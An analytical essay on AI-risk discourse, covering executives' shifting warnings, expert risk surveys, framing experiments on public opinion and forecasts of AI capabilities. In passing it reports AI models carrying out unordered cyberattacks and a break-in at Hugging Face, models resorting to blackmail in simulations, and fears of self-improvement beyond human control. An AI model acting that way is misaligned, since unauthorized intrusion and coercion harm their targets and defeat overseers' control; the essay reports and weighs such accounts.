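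Chief executives seldom have to choose between their warnings and their jobs, so their statements are harder to interpret. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate committee that if AI went wrong, it could go "quite wrong". He proposed an agency to license powerful models, independent audits, and tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape. He also told the senators that he held no shares in OpenAI. In May 2025, at another Senate committee's hearing on how to win the AI race, he opposed the requirement for prior approval that he had once proposed and said he wanted sensible rules that would not slow companies down.

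In 2023 the senators were worried about having regulated social media too late, and in 2025 about China. Each time, Altman told them something they were ready to hear, and he had little to lose by saying it. He may have changed his mind for good reasons, but neither statement is strong evidence of what he believed.

Amodei's position moved the other way. In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would carry on. He also described some people more worried than he was as "quasi-religious". Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, objected in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that the label lowered their status without answering their arguments. People make the same complaint about Amodei's own critics. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics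 aren’t convinced* reports that in June Anthropic asked AI companies, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began to build their own successors. That month, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei also compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, Tolkien's tree-like giant.

On September 12, four days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies had to slow the rate at which their models became more capable. Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, gives Amodei's two main reasons: AI might soon improve itself faster than companies could control it, and OpenAI's models had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had ordered. Amodei wanted outside evaluators to work permanently inside the companies.

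Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that other CEOs answered Dario Amodei within hours. Elon Musk, who had not joined the industry's earlier joint calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" at about 11 a.m. Sam Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and at 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

Amodei had changed only part of his position. He still thought that rivals in China would carry on, and concluded that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead. If American companies were nine months ahead, for example, they could delay by six months but not by twelve. He attributed his change to events since January, which makes it easier to trust than Altman's in 2025. But he was agreeing with a warning that had already spread around the world, from a man who had just left his company, and staying silent might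 have hurt him more than speaking out.

Altman appeared to make a bigger sacrifice when he said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. But three days earlier, Nolan had reported that the sale was already slipping toward the next year, so it is unclear how much Altman gave up. David Sacks dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. Whatever his motives, he was asking for the right thing, because a company that slowed down alone would give strong evidence of its sincerity by giving up so much. A refusal proves less than he suggested, since a sincere executive might also refuse for fear of handing the lead to someone worse.

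OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work while they investigated their models' break-ins. But OpenAI told reporters that on August 28 it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

Amodei told CBS News in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* that "for too long the industry lied" about AI's risks, which supports Coxon's claim that executives had been softening their words. In November he turned his September essay into proposals for legislation, and leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft also called for limits. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes him that month accusing other executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" because they repeated slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". This is partly an attack on their motives, but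 the claim about products can be checked by comparing what each company's products let users oversee and stop.

### Is a careful developer better than a careless one?

Executives who warn about AI while building it usually defend themselves by arguing that somebody will build very powerful AI whatever any one company does. They conclude that careful people should be at the forefront of building it, because they will do more safety research and can show governments what is possible.

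The usual reply is that another competitor makes everyone hurry. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent if a careless company gets there first and 10 percent if a careful one does. A careful company joins the race and has a one-in-three chance of winning. The overall risk is then

⅓ × 10% + ⅔ × 30% ≈ 23%,

which is better than 30 percent. But if the extra competition leads all the companies to cut corners, and adds 10 points to the risk whoever wins, the total is 33 percent, and the careful company has made things worse by joining. In this invented example, the defense works only if its presence adds less than about 7 points.

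History partly supports the reply. OpenAI began as a counterweight to Google, and Anthropic as a more careful OpenAI. Musk signed the call for a pause in March 2023 and announced his own AI company that July. Each founder could believe he was the careful one, while the number of competitors kept growing. But Anthropic employs many safety researchers, and its staff can criticize it in public, as Hubinger did. Whether those benefits outweigh the extra speed depends on how fast the field would have moved without Anthropic, which nobody can observe.

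Stanciuc calls the situation a trap in which everyone believes in the danger and nobody believes that stopping alone would help. If that is right, the natural test of an executive's sincerity is whether they work for rules that would bind their own company as well as its competitors. Doing so would require some sacrifice without letting competitors take the lead.

### Three prizewinners who disagree

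Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun won the Turing Award together for the same work, so a lack of understanding of neural networks cannot explain their dispute about AI's dangers. Hinton stresses that digital systems can share knowledge in a way people cannot, because a thousand copies of a model can each learn from different data and then pool what they have learned. Bengio worries most about systems that pursue goals. In 2025 he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop an AI that explains and predicts but does not act. LeCun thinks that language models lack an understanding of the physical world and will never reach human-level intelligence by growing larger. He expects later systems to have safe objectives built in.

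All three have a stake in their opinions. Bengio's non-profit needs donors who share his fear, and LeCun left Meta to start a company that builds the kind of AI he had long recommended instead of language models. The rapid progress of language models counts against his low opinion of them, but not directly against his view that engineers can make AI safe.

Reporters often rely on titles to establish authority. Lichtenberg introduces Hinton as a Nobel laureate, and Berkowitz does the same for Hassabis. Hinton shared the physics prize for his work on neural networks, and Hassabis shared the chemistry prize for predicting the shapes of proteins. Neither committee assessed their skill at forecasting. Predicting that AI will cause extinction requires judging how capable the systems will become, whether engineers can control them, how companies and governments will react, and whether people could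 resist a hostile system. A pioneer of neural networks deserves a good deal of deference on capabilities, some on control, and little more than any other clever person on the rest. That applies to LeCun's reassurance as much as to Hinton's alarm, and also to Coxon, whose job was to make models more capable and who had no special expertise in controlling them.

### What researchers answer in surveys

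Researchers risk little by giving their opinions in a survey, and they have little reason to pretend when it is anonymous. The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Katja Grace and her colleagues wrote to everyone who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 people answered in autumn 2023. In 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute carried out a much smaller survey of people who worked on long-term risks from AI.

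| Survey | Answers | Response rate | Outcome in the question | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bensinger, 2021 | 44 | 38% | A drastically less valuable future, because AI did not do what its deployers intended | 30% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 in all | 17% | AI causes extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power | 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | | | The same, through human inability to control AI | 10% |
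| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 in all | 15% | AI causes extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power | 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | | | The same, through human inability to control AI | 10% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | | | The same as the first, within 100 years | 5% |

The answers of 10 percent are odd because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered the two questions, but the narrower risk received the higher estimate in both years, which suggests that naming a cause made the disaster easier to imagine. Many respondents had probably never worked out a figure before being asked for one.

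Hubinger's estimate and the 10 percent from the 2022 survey are much further apart than they look, though Nolan finds them close. Hubinger was estimating the chance that every human dies within ten years, while the survey question had no deadline and also counted outcomes in which people survive but are left powerless.

The low response rate is another weakness. In 2023, 85 percent of those invited did not answer, and 45 percent of those who did saw at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. Without any information about the people who did not answer, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 7 to 92 percent. It is unlikely to be near either end, since AI Impacts offered payment and asked about many subjects besides risk. Still, the survey is better evidence that concern was common than of exactly how common it was. About 68 percent of respondents also thought good outcomes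 from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance.

For *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts to find out how well they knew the arguments about existential risk. While 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things such as resources and their own survival. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Field suggests that better explanation would help, but people who are already worried may also have more reason to read about the danger. His sample is too small to represent AI experts as a whole.

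Researchers who are concerned about AI do not necessarily support a halt. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, about 70 percent of 475 respondents opposed stopping research on human-level AI until there was a way to control it fully. About three quarters thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce such AI. The survey took place before the break-ins and mathematical results of 2026, and some respondents may answer differently now.

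Most respondents to these surveys work at universities, so their answers cannot confirm Marks's claim that worry increases with seniority at the AI companies. A company could test this by asking all its staff the 2023 survey questions anonymously and publishing the answers by rank, along with the share who declined to reply.

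## What experiments show about readers

Boosters, safety advocates and their critics all choose their words assuming that wording affects what the public thinks. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning people different texts to read and comparing their answers afterward. So far, explicit warnings have made readers more worried, at least for a few minutes, while describing AI in humanlike terms has made little difference. Hardly anyone has tested whether reading changes what people believe AI can do, although complaints about hype are mostly about its effect on those beliefs.

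### Three effects of the news

News coverage may influence which issues people think about, an effect called agenda-setting. If newspapers run a story about AI every day, readers may start to name AI among the country's important problems, whatever their opinion of it. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) quotes a well-known remark that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about".

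News can also change how people judge a subject by framing it. A story about AI in hospitals might focus on earlier diagnoses or on leaked medical records, and could be accurate either way.

Finally, news can change what people believe AI can do now or will be able to do in a few years. These beliefs can be right or wrong, and hype makes them wrong. They can also change without affecting whether people approve of AI, since someone who reads that AI can do a lawyer's work may be delighted or appalled.

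### Why surveys cannot show influence

Many researchers ask people what they read and what they think of AI, then look for a link. In *Artists or art thieves?*, Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,035 Americans and found that following technology news and watching science fiction both predicted support for AI image generators. *Media cultivation of public outlooks on artificial general intelligence* (2026) links exposure to news and entertainment about AI with people's estimates of how the technology will develop.

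Such links would appear even if the news influenced nobody. Imagine 300 technology enthusiasts and 700 other people. Among the enthusiasts, 80 percent support AI and 60 percent read technology news. Among the others, 30 percent support AI and 10 percent read technology news. Even if reading has no effect on support, 66 percent of the people who read technology news will support AI, compared with 38 percent of the people who don't read it, because enthusiasts are more likely to read it.

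Statistical adjustments account only for differences that the researchers measured. Following the same people over time is better. In an earlier American panel survey, Brewer and other researchers found that use of technology news predicted how support for AI changed, but enthusiasts might have grown more supportive anyway. *In AI We Trust* (2025) found that the link between Americans' media diets and their trust in the people managing AI differed between liberals and conservatives. The two groups may react differently to the same news or get different news.

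### Humanlike words and explicit warnings

Random assignment solves this problem because chance decides who reads what. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used it to test the complaint that phrases such as "the model thinks" mislead the public. Between January and May 2026, the researchers recruited Americans with no background in computing through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages taken from three published articles, and then answered more questions. The researchers excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right, which left 815 people.

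Four groups read neutral explanations, two about large language models and two about recommendation systems, which choose videos and products for users. Each topic had a humanlike version and a plain version with the same content. For example, readers of the humanlike text on language models learned that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while readers of the plain text learned that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group of 97 people, called the "Doomsday" group, read unedited warnings from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a newspaper report on Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and Anthropic's account of models that resorted to blackmail in simulations.

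The questions measured 13 outcomes. Participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility for various mishaps. They also rated the danger of losing control of AI, the value of safety testing and AI's effect on society. Six of the outcomes, plus an average of those six, were about AI replacing people.

Hou and colleagues measured the strength of their evidence with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data:

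BF = P(data | the text had an effect) / P(data | the text had no effect).

A factor of 10 means the data are ten times as likely if there was an effect as if there was none, and a factor of 1/10 means the reverse. The researchers treated anything between 1/3 and 3 as inconclusive. The table shows six of the outcomes and combines both technologies for the humanlike wording. It inverts factors below 1 and marks them "against".

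| Question | Change after the warnings | Evidence that the warnings had an effect | Evidence that humanlike wording had an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is AI good for society? | −0.40 points | 147,324 for | 8.2 against |
| Can testing make AI safe? | −0.32 points | 37 for | 8.0 against |
| Could people lose control of AI? | −0.14 points | 1.5 against (inconclusive) | 7.1 against |
| Will AI replace human experts? | +9 percentage points | 2.6 for (inconclusive) | 4.9 against |
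| Will AI match doctors? | −4 percentage points | 2.3 against (inconclusive) | 4.9 against |
| Will AI match teachers? | +4 percentage points | 1.8 against (inconclusive) | 1.8 against (inconclusive) |

Humanlike wording made little difference. The evidence favored no effect on every outcome but one of the 13, the question about matching teachers. Someone who had put the chance that such wording changes opinions of AI's value to society at 50 percent should now put it at about 11 percent. Hou and colleagues also cite two earlier experiments in which humanlike or trust-related language did not change people's overall judgments of AI products.

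These results depend on the researchers' assumption that a meaningful effect would typically be about an eighth of the scale, or half a point on a five-point scale. When they assumed effects half that size, the number of outcomes that clearly favored no effect fell from seven to two for language models and from ten to three for recommendation systems. The experiment is therefore good evidence against large effects but weak evidence against small ones, which could add up over years of reading. It still counts against the theory of LaCroix and colleagues that humanlike terms contribute much to hype.

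The warnings had a much clearer effect. After reading them, people had a lower opinion of AI's impact on society and less faith in safety testing. Hou and colleagues compared this Doomsday group's answers only with its own earlier ones. The four neutral groups moved slightly in the opposite direction on both questions, so the gap between them and the Doomsday group was about half a point on each.

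Participants rated different statements about losing control before and after the reading, and the later ones were more extreme, for example that humans might be unable to turn off advanced AI. Agreement fell in every group, but by only 0.14 points after the warnings, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 points after the neutral texts. The warnings therefore probably made people more afraid of losing control, although the before-and-after comparison within the warning group was inconclusive.

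Participants also described a picture of a person talking to a chatbot, before and after reading. The Doomsday group used more humanlike phrases afterward. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but their Bayes factor of 2.67 is inconclusive by their own standard.

### What readers expect AI to be able to do

The questions about doctors and teachers come closest to measuring beliefs about AI's abilities. Before reading the warnings, 35 percent of those with an opinion expected AI to manage medical treatment at least as well as doctors in 10 to 20 years, compared with 31 percent afterward. The share who expected AI to match teachers rose by four points. Fewer than 100 people answered each question, so both changes could easily be due to chance.

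If the idea of criti-hype is right, warnings should raise expectations of what AI can do, because a machine that could destroy civilization must be very capable. The answers about doctors and teachers do not support this, but the group was too small to rule it out. The result that comes closest to supporting it is the rise in the share who thought AI would replace human experts.

The experiment also leaves open whether humanlike descriptions of language models affect the answers to these two questions. People who read a humanlike description of language models became about five points more likely to expect AI to match doctors than people who read a plain one, and the difference for teachers was similar. Critics of humanlike wording would predict these differences, but neither is conclusive. An effect on the question about doctors looks less likely when the results for both technologies are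 combined, but this adds people who read about shopping and film recommendations, which have little to do with medicine. The long time span is another weakness, since people could change their minds about what AI can do this year without changing their answer about 20 years from now.

Menon and Zhang (2025), in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, tested whether dates change expectations by giving 2,440 American adults different forecasts of when "transformative AI" would arrive, from 2026 to 2060. ScienceBlog's *Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* dates the experiment to March 2024. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), forecasts of an earlier arrival made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, but did not meaningfully change when they expected job losses or whether they supported measures such as retraining. Participants may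 have disbelieved the forecasts, or believed them but expected employers to adopt the technology slowly.

Beliefs about AI's abilities change when people get specific information about work they know. In *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), researchers told tax firms how far certain occupations could be automated. Firms that received information about tax advisers and auditors also raised their estimates for tax clerks and assistants. Newspaper readers might not respond the same way, since they usually know much less about the jobs described.

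### Other experiments with one-sided texts

In *Trust, experience, and innovation*, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) found that Americans' concern about AI was linked to whether they had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT and how much they trusted science, among other things. The same researchers also ran a framing experiment with about 3,000 Americans in May 2024. Some people read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits, others read one on its risks, and a control group read only a definition of AI. The article on risks lowered ratings of AI's future impact on areas such as jobs and health care by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale, and the article on benefits raised them by half as much. The article on risks also increased support for federal regulation and reduced trust in science generally, while the article on benefits did neither.

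These are large effects for one short article, but the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on it and could not apply the same filter to the control group, which had no article. Participants also saw only one side, whereas people who follow the public debate often hear a reply.

Shorter messages have had smaller effects. In the 2021 experiment *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, 55 percent of people supported developing AI after reading that it might "spell the end of humanity". Support was 59 percent after a hopeful sentence and 58 percent with no message. Pictures of menacing robots from films made no difference.

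Experiments on narrower subjects are harder to apply to the public debate. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) found that telling people that scientists agreed increased support for AI with socially useful purposes. For *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), researchers wrote favorable and unfavorable news articles about robots that work alongside people. Participants rated the favorable articles more positively, which shows that they noticed the slant but not that they changed their minds about robots.

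*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys from a Harvard event in March 2026, where Nate Soares spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and then discussed objections to it. Among the 89 people who answered both the before and after surveys, the median estimate after the event was a 70 percent chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe loss of power. This is the most alarming number in these studies, but the design is one of the weakest, because there was no comparison group and people who spend an evening at such a talk are not typical of the public.

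Nobody knows how long these effects last. Hou and colleagues, Palm's group, and Hoes and Gilardi all questioned people in the same session as the reading. In Hoes and Gilardi's study, headlines about extinction raised concern about it without reducing concern about present harms. A reader who feels worried after eight pages of warnings may have forgotten them a week later, or may stay worried if later news reminds them of what they read.

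### Messages that campaigners test

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 warnings about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling.

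Among the six topics, messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, which performed the most consistently. Messages about weapons did moderately well, and those about existential risk came last. Most demographic groups ranked existential risk last or second to last, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

This method ranks messages against each other and doesn't measure whether any of them raised concern. A message about extinction could frighten everyone and still rank below one about jobs that frightened them more, so the ranking doesn't conflict with the experiments in which warnings of catastrophe worked. The test also didn't record whether anyone signed a petition or called a politician. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected that concern with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

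Each theme had three messages, so a single bad one could lower its average a lot. The mental health theme scored poorly mainly because of one message, in which an AI therapist made someone doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average rose to zero, meaning that people picked its remaining messages as best about as often as worst. The existential risk theme might also have scored higher with different messages.

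The researchers work for advocacy groups and a campaign agency, and they say openly that they want to mobilize the public. That is a reason to check their method, but the result does not flatter them. They say early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, yet they found that such warnings appealed least to others.

Google search data offer some evidence on agenda-setting. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the 2023 open letters, and searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots. The timing suggests that these stories got people thinking about regulation in a way that the letters had not. However, this evidence does not come from an experiment, and most people who worry about something never search for it.

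Warnings of catastrophe may work better after warnings about more familiar problems. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious held focus groups with liberal and conservative men and women, who recorded their reactions to messages as they heard them. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the case for safeguards that worked with all four groups began with present problems such as lost jobs and harm to children, then turned to the break-in at Hugging Face, and after that to future catastrophe. Nobody heard the same messages in a different order, so it is unclear whether the order mattered.

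### Learning by using

People may learn what AI can do mainly by using it. If so, news coverage matters less than its critics and writers suppose. Zhou and colleagues point out that the public could try chatbots almost at once, unlike earlier new technologies such as nanotechnology. About 89 percent of the people in Hou's experiment had already used a chatbot, which may be why a few humanlike verbs didn't change their opinions.

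People who use AI tend to think better of it. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), users were much more likely than non-users to report a good experience with AI, as would be expected, since non-users had little experience to report. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026) explains that a survey taken at one time cannot show whether using AI improves people's attitudes or people who already like AI choose to use it, and that limit applies to these results too.

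Two German experiments from August 2025, reported in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026), come closer to comparing reading with use. In the first, 862 people read an article about a chatbot that answered patients' questions better than doctors did. A hopeful version raised trust by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale compared with a worrying one, but the effect practically disappeared when the article stressed the chatbot's warmth or machinelike precision instead of describing it in neutral terms.

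In the second experiment, 868 people read a hopeful or worrying article about AI and labor shortages and then used a chatbot to learn about a different subject. The article had no detectable direct effect on how they rated the chatbot. The worrying version made people more afraid, which lowered their trust slightly, by about 0.05 points. This fits the idea that using a chatbot affects people's views more than reading about AI does. But the article was different from the one in the first experiment, and no group read it without also using the chatbot, so the results can't show whether use made the difference.

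Studies that follow people as they use AI suggest that experience corrects some expectations. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), people who developed scientific ideas with AI found it more useful but slower than they had expected. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people three times and found that their most optimistic expectations softened slightly, especially about work. Neither result shows what would have happened to similar people who did not use AI.

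Experience with AI can also mislead people. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which experienced programmers expected AI tools to speed them up by 24 percent. Afterward they believed the tools had sped them up by about 20 percent, but they had actually taken 19 percent longer. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but people can still misjudge how much a tool helps them. People also learn only about the systems they use. Someone who knows a free chatbot well still has to rely on the news to learn what the most advanced systems can do, and on forecasts to guess what will come next.

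### An experiment that would fill the gap

Very little research examines what the public expects AI to be able to do. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviews 251 publications on public attitudes to AI. Nearly 60 percent relied on surveys, and only 12.4 percent, or about 31, used survey experiments. Hardly any of the empirical studies covered artificial general intelligence, the subject of the loudest promises and warnings. Most experiments since the review have measured approval, trust or worry.

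A better experiment would ask about abilities directly. Participants could estimate the chance that the best AI system can do each of 20 tasks today, such as fixing a fault in a large program or folding a basket of laundry, and the chance that one will be able to by the end of 2028. Researchers would test the present abilities themselves and score each estimate by its squared error, so lower scores would be better. A person who gave a 90 percent chance to something AI cannot do would score 0.81, and one who gave it 30 percent would score 0.09. This would show whether an article made readers' estimates more accurate or only raised them.

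The same questionnaire could cover agenda-setting by asking people to name the country's most important problems before AI is mentioned. It could also cover framing by asking whether AI is good for society. The questions should be identical each time to avoid the difficulty with Hou's questions about losing control.

Each person would be randomly assigned to spend four weeks reading product news based on company claims, warnings of catastrophe, articles that checked claims against evidence, or ordinary AI news. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* provides a model for the ordinary news, a *Wired* article about AI that does not mention extinction. Half of each group, also chosen at random, would spend an hour a week using a leading AI system for their own work. This would allow a fair comparison between learning about AI by reading and learning by using it.

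Participants would answer the questions before the four weeks, at the end, and again ten days and two months later. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), an experiment about correcting misconceptions, followed people for the same periods. Between 8 and 20 percent of each group had dropped out by two months, so long follow-ups are practical.

Researchers would need about 1,470 people in each reading group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 35 to 40 percent in the share who expect AI to match doctors. To allow for a fifth dropping out, they would have to recruit about 7,400 people in total, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi had. Testing whether using AI makes people less susceptible to what they read would take roughly four times as many.

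## What people expect of AI, and how past forecasts turned out

Few experiments have tested what shapes people's expectations of AI, but several large surveys have recorded those expectations. In August 2026 Anthropic put mostly the same questions to 10,980 American adults and 1,334 of its own employees. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91 percent of the staff who answered expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of the public. Over half of the staff, but only 5 percent of American workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then.

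The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do today, but their answers differed for later years. Park (2026) explains in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean summary of the study, that respondents saw eight tasks, from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level discovery. They said when AI would be able to do each one as well as a skilled expert, whether or not anyone would use it for that. In both groups, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong.

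Daily experience may explain much of the gap. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Among people who used AI at work, 59 percent of the staff said it cut a task to a quarter of the usual time or less, compared with 26 percent of the public. But people who already expected very powerful AI were more likely to join the company, so the staff's agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

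The figure for the public, 39 percent, is also uncertain. The respondents had signed up for an online panel, so they may differ from other Americans in ways that weighting cannot correct. Depending on the question, 12 to 21 percent answered "don't know", and the researchers left those people out of the percentages. Counting them would lower the figure to between 31 and 34 percent. When the polling firm repeated the questions in late September with 7,613 people, the figure had risen to 44 percent. OpenAI's solution to a famous mathematical problem and Jacob Coxon's resignation had both made news on September 8, and either could have contributed to the rise.

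The 39 percent figure is the share of Americans who said they expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, not the public's estimate of the chance of one. If every American put the chance at 45 percent, nobody would say they expected a discovery.

### A panel with a harder milestone

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026, in which the median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Anthropic's survey, with its 91 percent by 2030, asked about a very different achievement, so its result can't be compared directly with these much later dates.

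Under the institute's definition, AGI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. It can cost no more than five times as much to run as the human, and most of the panel has to agree that such a system exists. An AI that discovered a new class of antibiotics but gave poor tax advice would meet Anthropic's milestone without meeting this definition, so someone could consistently expect the discovery in 2029 and AGI in 2050.

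The 2050 date also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80 percent chance. If it does, that expert saw a 25 percent chance of its arriving by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about

80% × 50% = 40%,

and the chance by 2039 is about 20 percent. On these figures, AGI becomes more likely than not only in the late 2050s. This is a rough calculation, because it combines medians from many people's answers, but it shows how a headline date can sound earlier than the forecast behind it.

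The table compares the three groups. Its "time horizon" is METR's measure of the longest software tasks, by the time they take a human, that the best model completes with 80 percent success.

| Median or average answer | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year when it reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
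| AI's impact by 2040, on a scale to 10 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Expect a good effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

Within three weeks, most of the rise the groups had forecast for 2026 had happened. METR's figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That passed the public's forecast nearly eight months early and almost reached the experts' forecast.

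Many panelists had answered the question about AI's impact nine months earlier. On a scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9, the superforecasters had since raised their average by 0.39 points, the experts by 0.20 and the public by 0.07. The superforecasters, who forecast for a living or nearly so, seem to have revised their opinions more readily than the other groups.

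### Expectation and approval

How large people expect AI's effects to be doesn't determine whether they welcome them. In the institute's panel, experts and superforecasters expected larger effects than the public and were also more likely to expect good ones. Wiblin, who interviewed Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center in 2025 about Pew's surveys, describes a similar "night and day" gap between an apprehensive public and optimistic AI experts. But Anthropic's staff expect larger effects than almost anyone, and some of them think AI might kill everybody.

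The best recent evidence on approval of AI in the United States comes from five surveys compared in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Roser, 2026). Roser included only surveys that recruited people at random, because volunteers for online polls can be badly unrepresentative. In one volunteer poll, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, 3 percent agreed.

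All five surveys found more negative opinions of AI than positive ones, but the margin depended heavily on the wording. Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and 37 percent did, leaving 52 percent more concerned and 9 percent more excited. Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, and 55 percent said harm and 34 percent said good. A newspaper could use the Pew survey to report that hardly any Americans are positive about AI, or the Quinnipiac survey to report that a third are.

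Pew Research Center has asked its question every year since 2021, so its results show when opinion changed. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023. It has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since then, despite three more years of warnings and large gains in what AI can do. However, Pew's latest survey took place in June 2026, before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and before the resignations and "hoax" posts of September.

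The AP-NORC polling center surveyed 2,140 randomly recruited adults between September 24 and 28, after those events. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64 percent considered the pace of AI development too fast, a quarter about right and 8 percent too slow. Among Democrats, 76 percent considered it too fast, as did 54 percent of Republicans. Similar shares of the two parties also wanted the government to give high priority to promoting innovation and to keeping AI under human control. So people who find the pace too fast may still want the technology.

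Expectations of AI can rise while approval falls. In an Economist/YouGov poll, 71 percent of Americans said AI was developing too quickly and 51 percent said it was moving faster than they had expected, according to TechRadar's *New study finds most Americans think the pace of AI development*. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes the same mixture of expectation and concern. Roser would have excluded both polls because YouGov's panel consists of volunteers.

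Young Americans have become more negative about AI even as they have taken it up, which complicates the idea that people warm to AI as they use it. Gallup found that the share of Americans aged 18 to 29 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27 percent in 2024 to 36 percent in 2025 and 47 percent in 2026. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that roughly one in four American adults now uses a chatbot every day, yet more of them expect AI to have a bad effect on society than a good one.

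Roser also cites a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026, in which 73 percent of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. He concludes that most Americans believe there is such a risk. That is true in the weak sense that they don't rule it out, but the pollsters did not ask how likely respondents thought it was, and a parent who puts the chance at 1 percent might reasonably be very concerned.

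### Forecasts since 2016

Nobody yet knows whether the public or Anthropic's staff will be right about 2030, but many earlier forecasts can now be checked. This is easiest when a forecast includes a date, as Herbert Simon's 1957 predictions did. The table below lists some of the best-known forecasts from promoters, sceptics and people worried about AI, along with two from forecasting panels.

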